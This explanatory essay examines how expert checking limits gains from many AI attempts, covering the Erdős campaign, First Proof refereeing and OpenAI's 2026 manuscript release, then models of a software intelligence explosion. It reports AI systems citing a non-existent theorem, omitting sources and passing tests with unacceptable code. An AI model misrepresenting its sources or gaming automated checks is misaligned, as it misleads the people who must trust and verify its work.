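Delays start before the experts reach their limit. In a textbook model with random arrivals and checking times, a candidate waits an average of 1/(μ − λ) weeks for its verdict, where μ is the number of candidates the experts can check each week and λ is the average number that arrive. If the experts can check 20 a week, the average wait is less than a day when ten candidates arrive each week and a week when 19 do.

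Extra attempts can even reduce the number of accepted results. Many of the additional candidates will come from harder problems, where false positives make up a larger share of what passes. If going from 2,000 attempts to 4,000 lowers s from 50% to 30%, the experts accept six results a week instead of ten. A longer queue helps only if the experts can tell in advance which candidates to read first.

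Reviewers' workload depends more on the number of problems than on the number of attempts at each one. If an agent tries a hundred repairs for one software fault and submits only the best, the maintainer has one repair to review. Reviewers have more to check when a company submits its system's best results for many different problems, as AI companies now do in mathematics.

### From 700 problems to 13 results

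*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) gives figures for each stage of one such campaign. In December 2025, Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, attempted the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open on Bloom's website. Its own checker, which reads proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, passed 212 answers as possibly correct.

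Mathematicians then filtered the answers. Most did not specialise in the relevant fields, so they worked quickly and accepted some errors of judgement to leave a manageable number for a smaller group of specialists. That group examined 27 candidates closely and asked outside experts for help when a proof was correct but might not be new.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers the AI checker passed | 212 |
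| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, full or partial | 5 |

The AI checker had therefore passed more than twice as many flawed answers as correct ones. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to ask, and many of those solutions were trivial. Sometimes the website or Erdős's paper had left out a condition. More often a technical term had several valid meanings, and nobody had told Aletheia which one the website used. On Erdős 75, Aletheia correctly solved a fairly hard problem as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then pointed out that the printed version was a mistake.

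Eight of the 13 counted results had been found before. For five of them, Aletheia found a solution that someone had already published. For the other three, it produced its own proof, and people later found an earlier one. The remaining five results were complete solutions to Erdős 652 and 1051, and solutions to one part each of Erdős 654, 935 and 1040. The team's experts judged that none of these five would merit a research paper by itself, although Erdős 1051 led to one after mathematicians and AI systems generalised the result.

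Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest step was searching the literature and working out what each problem was supposed to mean. At one point they had counted nine new solutions, but the correct count was five. Erdős 1089 had already been answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to know that they had settled an Erdős problem. Erdős 397 was a variant of a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly describes the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit.

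Aletheia's run took a week, and the paper appeared about seven weeks after the run ended. Some of that time went into writing, but the delay is still roughly as long as the queue argument implies. The figures don't give a success rate for the model, because people did not examine the 488 answers that the AI checker rejected, some of which may have been correct.

### Thirty referees for 39 proofs

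Abouzaid, Srivastava and their fellow organisers had submissions for the second batch of First Proof problems refereed much as a journal would. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems each made one submission per problem, except that one system lost a submission to a technical fault. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June 2026 and did not know which system had written which proof.

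Of the 39 submissions, the editors rated five essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19. The 17 passing submissions covered seven of the ten problems.

If all 30 referees worked for both days, each submission took about a day and a half of expert time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten submissions for $117, or about $12 each. If an expert's time costs $500 a day, checking each submission cost about $770, 65 times what it cost ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to produce one. The most successful system, which made many calls to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and other models, cost about $350 per submission, less than half the cost of checking.

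According to the reports, the reading was slow because AI systems tended to work through routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the quoted statement was essentially the one ChatGPT had to prove. In another proof, ChatGPT cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", a distinction that a non-specialist could easily miss.

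One submission relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to work out how to prove it, so checking the proof turned into research.

Correct proofs could also be laborious to check. One referee found an essentially flawless proof quite difficult to check line by line because its technical arguments were tangled and barely explained. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem, and two of them did not cite the paper. They still passed, because the organisers had told referees not to mark a correct proof below "minor revisions" for bad citations.

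The referees also recognised originality. One system proved a result about a randomly disturbed heat equation in a new way, with a stronger intermediate result than the one in the human proof. Lean could have confirmed that such a proof was correct, but the referees needed to know the field to see that the approach was new.

### The 722 manuscripts

No comparable group of referees was ready to check the 372 results that OpenAI published on October 6, 2026. The release consisted of 722 manuscripts, because many results came with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. On its own page, OpenAI says only that it is sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and will add more.

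A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports repository figures showing that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If that is 42% of the 372 results, Lean had checked about 156, and people would have to judge the other 216 or so. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative puts the share published without full verification at about 50%. The two figures may refer to different dates or ways of counting.

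The reports also disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti.bg credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae credits outside experts.

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but that is a poor estimate of how many contain errors, since experts could have read only a fraction of them in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming, at about 40 pages.

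At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per submission, refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert work. Thirty referees could finish in about 37 working days. Mathematicians could manage that once, if enough of the right specialists agreed. But First Proof limited submissions to 12 pages, so longer manuscripts would take more time. The model could also produce another batch while the referees worked.

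Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Readers could then have started with results they did not need to check for errors, while OpenAI formalised more of the rest. But they still would not have known which results were worth their time, and a result nobody was looking for takes as long to check as one that many people want. Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against what experts believed.

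OpenAI's claim about its method, that one prompt to one agent was usually enough, also needs checking. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating it as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians use the function to study how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis's proof, completed with AI in November 2026, includes about 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading 1,000 lines an hour would need 17,000 hours to read them, or more than eight years of full-time work.

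Nobody has to read a whole Lean proof to know that it is correct, because a small core program, called the kernel, checks every step. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that passing this check establishes that one exact formal statement follows from the stated axioms, definitions and libraries. It does not establish that the statement is the one people intended, that the result is new, or that it matters.

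For the Riemann hypothesis, the first of these judgements is manageable, because the statement takes only a few lines once a library defines the zeta function. A mathematician can read those lines and the definitions behind them to confirm that nobody has added an extra assumption. Novelty is also easy to judge, because the problem has been famous since 1859 and people would almost certainly have noticed an earlier correct proof. Both judgements were much harder for the Erdős problems that Aletheia tried, because few people had examined the wording of each problem or knew the scattered papers that might already answer it.

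Learning from the proof is harder. Mathematicians value proofs partly for methods they can use elsewhere, and those methods are hard to find in 17 million lines of code. People need a shorter written account, and then someone has to confirm that it describes the same argument as the code.

A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore secure, but the paper does not present the argument that Lean verified.

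Secrecy can reduce the number of people who can check a result. In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, rests on sound foundations. The company gave the proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. The physicists said they wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. For two other results announced that day, OpenAI published the model's output, so any expert could start checking them.

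### Code review and laboratory tests

Software can also pass an automatic check without being good enough to use. The AI evaluation organisation METR examined this in a 2026 note, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. It asked maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review AI-written fixes for bugs drawn from the SWE-bench Verified test set. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests.

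That estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, which METR measured by mixing in human repairs that the projects had accepted. Some of the rejected AI repairs did not fully fix the fault or broke something else, and others fell short of the project's coding standards. The agents came from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, could not respond to the reviewers' comments. Current agents may do better, but the tests would still not measure everything a maintainer cares about.

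If half of the passing repairs are unacceptable, a maintainer has to review two, on average, for every one they accept. An agent could revise some of the rejected repairs until they are acceptable, but the maintainer may have to review each revision too.

In drug research, the final check is a clinical trial, which can take years, so companies use cheaper tests on molecules, cells or animals to choose among compounds. These tests predict success in patients imperfectly. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley argued that the accuracy of such tests matters far more than most people in the industry assumed. In their model, raising the correlation between a test's results and the outcome in patients by 0.1 could outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in the number of compounds tested.

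The bell-curve formula for imperfect scores gives a similar answer. If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the compounds' true values, the best-scoring of a million compounds is on average 1.95 standard deviations better than a typical one. A test with a correlation of 0.5 does as well with about 12,000 compounds, over 80 times fewer. The advantage is smaller if the weaker test screens only 10,000 compounds, because the better test then needs fewer than 600 to match it.

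Scannell and Bosley used this to offer a possible explanation for why the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though testing compounds became enormously cheaper. If the tests had become less predictive, perhaps because researchers had already cured the diseases that had the best tests, testing more compounds could not make up for it. Their model shows that less predictive tests could account for the trend, but it does not establish that they caused it.

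AI can now supply many candidates of reasonable quality. In November 2026, OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. The tests showed evidence of binding to all five target molecules OpenAI had chosen. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 20 would give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

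A laboratory can test 20 proteins for binding without much trouble, so the method works well at this stage. But to become a medicine, a protein that binds must also have the desired effect and be safe, and testing for this requires experiments on cells, animals and finally patients. More binding proteins mean more candidates for these later tests, and the capacity to run them has not grown to match.

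### How far AI can do the checking

AI can raise the experts' capacity μ, which the queue argument treats as fixed. Formalising and verifying the Navier–Stokes proof took less than a fifth as long as finding it, going by the figures in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős benchmark accepts only Lean proofs, so it doesn't need referees to check correctness.

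AI can also help search the literature. Aletheia had already found a published solution to Erdős 333 when people on social media started crediting GPT-5.2 Pro with solving it, and Feng and colleagues quickly corrected the mistake. Aletheia's checker also reduced the number of answers that humans had to grade from 700 to 212. If the number of candidates doubles and such tools double the number of checks, the number of accepted results doubles too.

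So far, though, the help has been uneven. OpenAI was able to formalise a proof as long as the one for Navier–Stokes, but more than half of the main results it released in October had no Lean proof. OpenAI says its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for its ten August results. In First Proof, the academic teams' systems tried to check their own citations, but referees found missing or incorrect references in six of the nine submissions from the most successful of these systems.

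The gain also depends on which part of the check AI takes over. Suppose an expert spends four hours deciding whether a proof is correct and one hour deciding whether it answers the right question and is new. The expert can then judge eight proofs in a 40-hour week, or 40 if Lean takes over the first task completely. If the first task takes one hour and the second takes four, using Lean raises the number only from eight to ten. The Aletheia campaign was closer to this second case. Its experts spent longest on working out what the problems meant and whether anyone had already solved them, and Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification cannot help with either.

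## What selection from many attempts means for forecasts of AI progress

When experts have to judge every result, extra attempts soon stop speeding up the work. Much of AI research avoids this limit because its results can be scored automatically, for example by how quickly a model trains. Forecasters would like to know whether a success that took thousands of attempts is an early sign that a later model will succeed in one attempt. They disagree about whether millions of AI systems doing research in parallel would make AI improve much faster.

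### From thousands of attempts to one

Models did well on ARC-AGI-1 by making many attempts before they could do well cheaply. François Chollet published this set of puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs per puzzle and used the example pairs to pick out the promising ones. This solved 43% of a set of puzzles that ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not publish. GPT-4o solved about 5% when it answered directly.

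In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize later estimated that the second result cost about $4,500 per puzzle. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, roughly 1/390 of the o3 cost. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% at 52 cents per puzzle.

If prices kept falling at the first of those rates, a result that takes 390 attempts today would, in a year, cost what one attempt costs now. But prices fell unevenly. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 53% at its medium setting. The comparison also mixes single attempts with selection, since the Pro setting may run several attempts internally and ARC Prize accepts either of two answers to each puzzle.

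The pattern may hold elsewhere, because even one success in a thousand attempts gives reinforcement learning something to reward. But the successes have to come from sound work. Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH predicted very little, since a list of common answers could beat it. ARC-AGI-1 is also a favourable example because it became famous and AI companies worked hard on it. Tests where making many attempts worked but later models made little progress would attract less attention.

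### When many attempts fail

Epoch AI examined a case where extra attempts helped less and less in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch ran GPT-5 on it 32 times and found that each doubling of the number of runs added fewer solved problems than the last, which suggested that the share of problems solved at least once would level off at about 50%. Together, all the models Epoch had tested had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Epoch estimated that even with far more attempts, the models of October 2025 would solve less than 70% of the problems.

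In March 2026, seven months after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same problems, the level that repeated runs of GPT-5 were expected to approach but not pass. Epoch's estimate concerned only the models of the time, so this result doesn't refute it. But such a ceiling is a poor forecast of the next model's score, because a new model changes the success rate on each problem, not only the number of attempts.

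### The same model with a different number of attempts

Which of two solvers looks better can depend on how many attempts each gets. In 2024, METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks such as speeding up code for a graphics chip. The experts worked for eight hours at a time. The agents could split the same total time into many shorter runs, some lasting only 30 minutes, and the best run counted.

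With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, enough for four full attempts by an expert group or as many as 64 short ones by an agent, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Whether AI appears to have overtaken human researchers therefore depends on the total time allowed.

Current models are far stronger, but their scores still depend on the budget. Understanding AI describes a test from the system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest gain. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. The larger groups were therefore mainly faster, though someone who saw only the two-hour results could conclude that they were more capable.

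A forecaster who compares an old model's pass@1 with a new model's pass@5 can mistake the gain from extra attempts for progress. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 21 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4 at pass@5 than at pass@1.

### Models of an intelligence explosion

Forecasts of a "software intelligence explosion" depend on what additional AI researchers can achieve. In this scenario, AI systems take over all AI research and improve their own software. The same chips can then run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further.

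Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in a month and a half. The doublings keep getting faster, and in the model infinitely many happen within eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

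The dividing line is whether the work needed for a doubling grows more slowly than the workforce. Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 3 it takes 63% as long, and at r = 0.7 it takes 35% longer. Even a fizzle could bring rapid change. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

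Forethought cites an estimate of r = 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. But in the toy model, two researchers write twice as many useful papers as one. Forethought's growth curves also leave out what economists call "stepping on toes", the loss when researchers duplicate or obstruct each other's work.

A later model treats this effect as a separate number. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the growth of software quality A over time as

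dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here E is the amount of research labour, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures the effect of adding researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of software improvement. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. Doubling the labour then multiplies the rate by 2^1.40, or about 2.6.

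Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Each doubling of A makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The 2.6 is surprisingly high, since economists usually put λ between 0 and 1. But lowering λ alone would be a mistake, because historical data constrain the ratio λ/β, which equals r, more than they constrain either number alone. If software and research labour have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of labour, and many pairs of λ and β fit equally well. With λ = 0.6 and the same ratio, β would be about 0.43. Each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take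 about three years instead of a year and a half. In this model, a smaller effect from each added researcher would therefore delay the explosion but not prevent it.

Uncertainty about r is more damaging. The 90% ranges for the three fields run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a fizzle. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from more computation, which would make the estimates of r too high. Their calculation also leaves out shortages of computation and data. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on Forethought's argument.

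### How large the workforce would be

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Agents on RE-Bench produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and they count that many tokens as one researcher's day of work. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens would equal the work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that AI systems with expert ability will cost about as much to run as today's.

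The estimate also depends on how many attempts a day's useful work takes. If it takes 50, the 20 million researchers do the work of 400,000. Forethought makes a similar point about early systems, which might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million of them would equal only a few thousand experts. Both numbers could still be much larger than an AI company's research staff, and efficiency improvements would increase them.

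A jump from thousands of researchers to millions is well outside the model's data. If λ = 1.40 held over that range, a thousand times as many researchers would make software improve about 16,000 times as fast. Chan and colleagues don't rely on this jump, since their calculation starts from today's pace. They also acknowledge that their equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, and cite Trammell's work on the subject.

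### A limit on usable effort

Trammell accepts that ideas get harder to find and that more researchers help, but adds a limit on how many can work usefully at once. In his model,

usable effort = the smaller of (research inputs, parallelization technology)

Parallelization technology is whatever makes it possible to divide research and recombine the results, such as the software Anthropic has developed for teams of agents. Better simulators and faster chips can also raise the limit. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than this limit in the past. That could change if automation suddenly provides millions of researchers.

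Trammell distinguishes three cases for what happens next, depending on how quickly the limit rises. They are easiest to follow in Forethought's toy model, where the number of AI researchers doubles each time and the work needed grows by half.

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, it never matters, and the explosion takes eight months as before.
- If the limit rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the work gets harder, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If the number who can work usefully grows 1.6-fold with each doubling of software, the eight months become 32.
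- If the limit rises only as fast as the work gets harder, 1.5-fold in this example, software doubles every two months without speeding up.

Trammell thinks the limit could jump once, when research is automated, because AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. After that, raising the limit further is a research problem with the same difficulties as any other. Historical estimates of r therefore remain useful in his model, but they are not enough to determine whether an explosion would happen. An r below 1 still rules one out, but if r is above 1, the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, which almost nobody has measured.

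### What groups of agents have achieved so far

Naam compares the assumptions in these models with experiments on groups of agents, where scores on hard problems rise at best logarithmically with the number of agents. If research speed behaved the same way, an explosion would be impossible in models where each doubling of software takes a fixed percentage more work than the last. The work needed for each doubling would grow exponentially, while doubling the workforce would add only a constant amount of speed.

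The table shows how many months each doubling of software takes in Forethought's toy model under four assumptions. In the last column, each time the number of researchers doubles, their total output rises by one paper a month.

| Doubling of software | All researchers useful | Useful number grows 1.6-fold | Useful number grows 1.5-fold | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
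| Second | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Sixth | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Eighth | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

If returns are logarithmic, progress speeds up at first exactly as it does in the explosion, then slows down. Early acceleration would therefore be weak evidence about which column is right.

Naam also uses data from inside OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If output followed a power of the number of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1. But the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are available to run them, and it doesn't reflect whether the experiments were better chosen. Naam tentatively estimates that the present feedback loop is a fifth to a tenth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

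The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of λ is more favourable, between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which is similar to economists' estimates for human teams. In a passage quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), Ord explains that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance, so each needed only half as many and the group could finish in half the time. At his values of λ, ten times as many agents achieve as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and another author of the Chan paper, thinks this suggests that groups of agents make an explosion somewhat more likely.

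### From test scores to research speed

Ord and Naam may disagree less than their figures suggest, because they measure different things. Suppose a single agent's score rises by 10 points each time it gets ten times as many tokens, and λ is 0.6. Ten agents then score 6 points more than one, a hundred score 12 points more and a thousand score 18 points more, so the score grows logarithmically with the number of agents, as Naam finds. The same groups match a single agent given about 4, 16 and 63 times as many tokens, which is a power law, as Ord finds. The λ in the explosion models applies to research effort, not test scores. A logarithmic curve on a test is therefore compatible with a λ well above zero, though it does not support one as high as 1.40.

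A test with a maximum score adds another distortion, because the score can level off while the chance of finishing a long job keeps growing. If more agents raise the share of correct steps from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, the second gain is half as large as the first. But the chance of completing a hundred-step job without an error rises from about 0.003% to 0.6% and then to 8%. And if the value of research ideas has a heavy tail, a score with a maximum does not measure how much the best of them is worth.

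Most of the experiments also used models or groups that are small compared with those in the forecasts. Wang and colleagues' teams, for example, had at most 100 members and mostly ran on a small model, while Naam extends his curves from a hundred agents to a billion. According to Understanding AI, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley found one task that a team could complete but a single agent never finished, even with plenty of time. This is a single example, but it conflicts with the idea that more agents only save time.

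Test results can also mislead in the other direction, because researchers choose tasks that a program can score. *TasteVal* (2026) measures "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, on tasks that use one graphics chip and return fast, reliable scores. Taste doubled with every 4.6 points on an index of general AI ability. The AI Futures Project had assumed about 8 points in its forecasting model. With the new figure, the share of simulations in which better taste alone causes ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%.

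That is a large change to infer from one set of small tasks. The researchers call it a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that taste improves at the same rate in research on the largest models, where experiments run in parallel on far more chips. It also applies only once AI does all the research. But it suggests that progress could speed up through better judgement in each AI researcher rather than through more researchers, a route that Naam's curves don't cover. Trammell lists the same route among those that his limit on parallel work leaves open.

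Direct measurements of research speed avoid the problem of translating test scores, but they cannot isolate the effect of running more agents. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there had accelerated in late 2025. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. The assessment relies on unpublished data and an internal measure of ability, and it doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of more agents.

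In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) uses METR's findings to help argue that automated research will soon pack a great deal of progress into a single year. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Noam Brown is more cautious. According to Understanding AI, he doesn't expect groups of agents to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

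### An experiment that could narrow the range

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how much progress each group makes. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then rerun the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes.

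Every group has to start from the same version of the training program. Otherwise a large group that had already found the easy improvements would seem less efficient just because the remaining ones were harder. Progress is better measured by how many times the speed has doubled than by seconds saved, because training time can't fall below zero and counting seconds would make later improvements look small.

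Another approach would be to study the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. If most of them work without the others, many researchers could have found them at the same time, but if each one helps only after the one before, extra researchers would have had to wait.

The closest results so far come from other tasks. Anthropic's comparison of 1 to 100 agents varied both group size and time, and Wang and colleagues saw scores fall when teams grew from 64 members to 100. Both suggest that the useful group size for a single problem is currently in the tens, unless time is short. But neither experiment measured how quickly that size rises as models and coordination tools improve, and Trammell's three cases differ in that rate.
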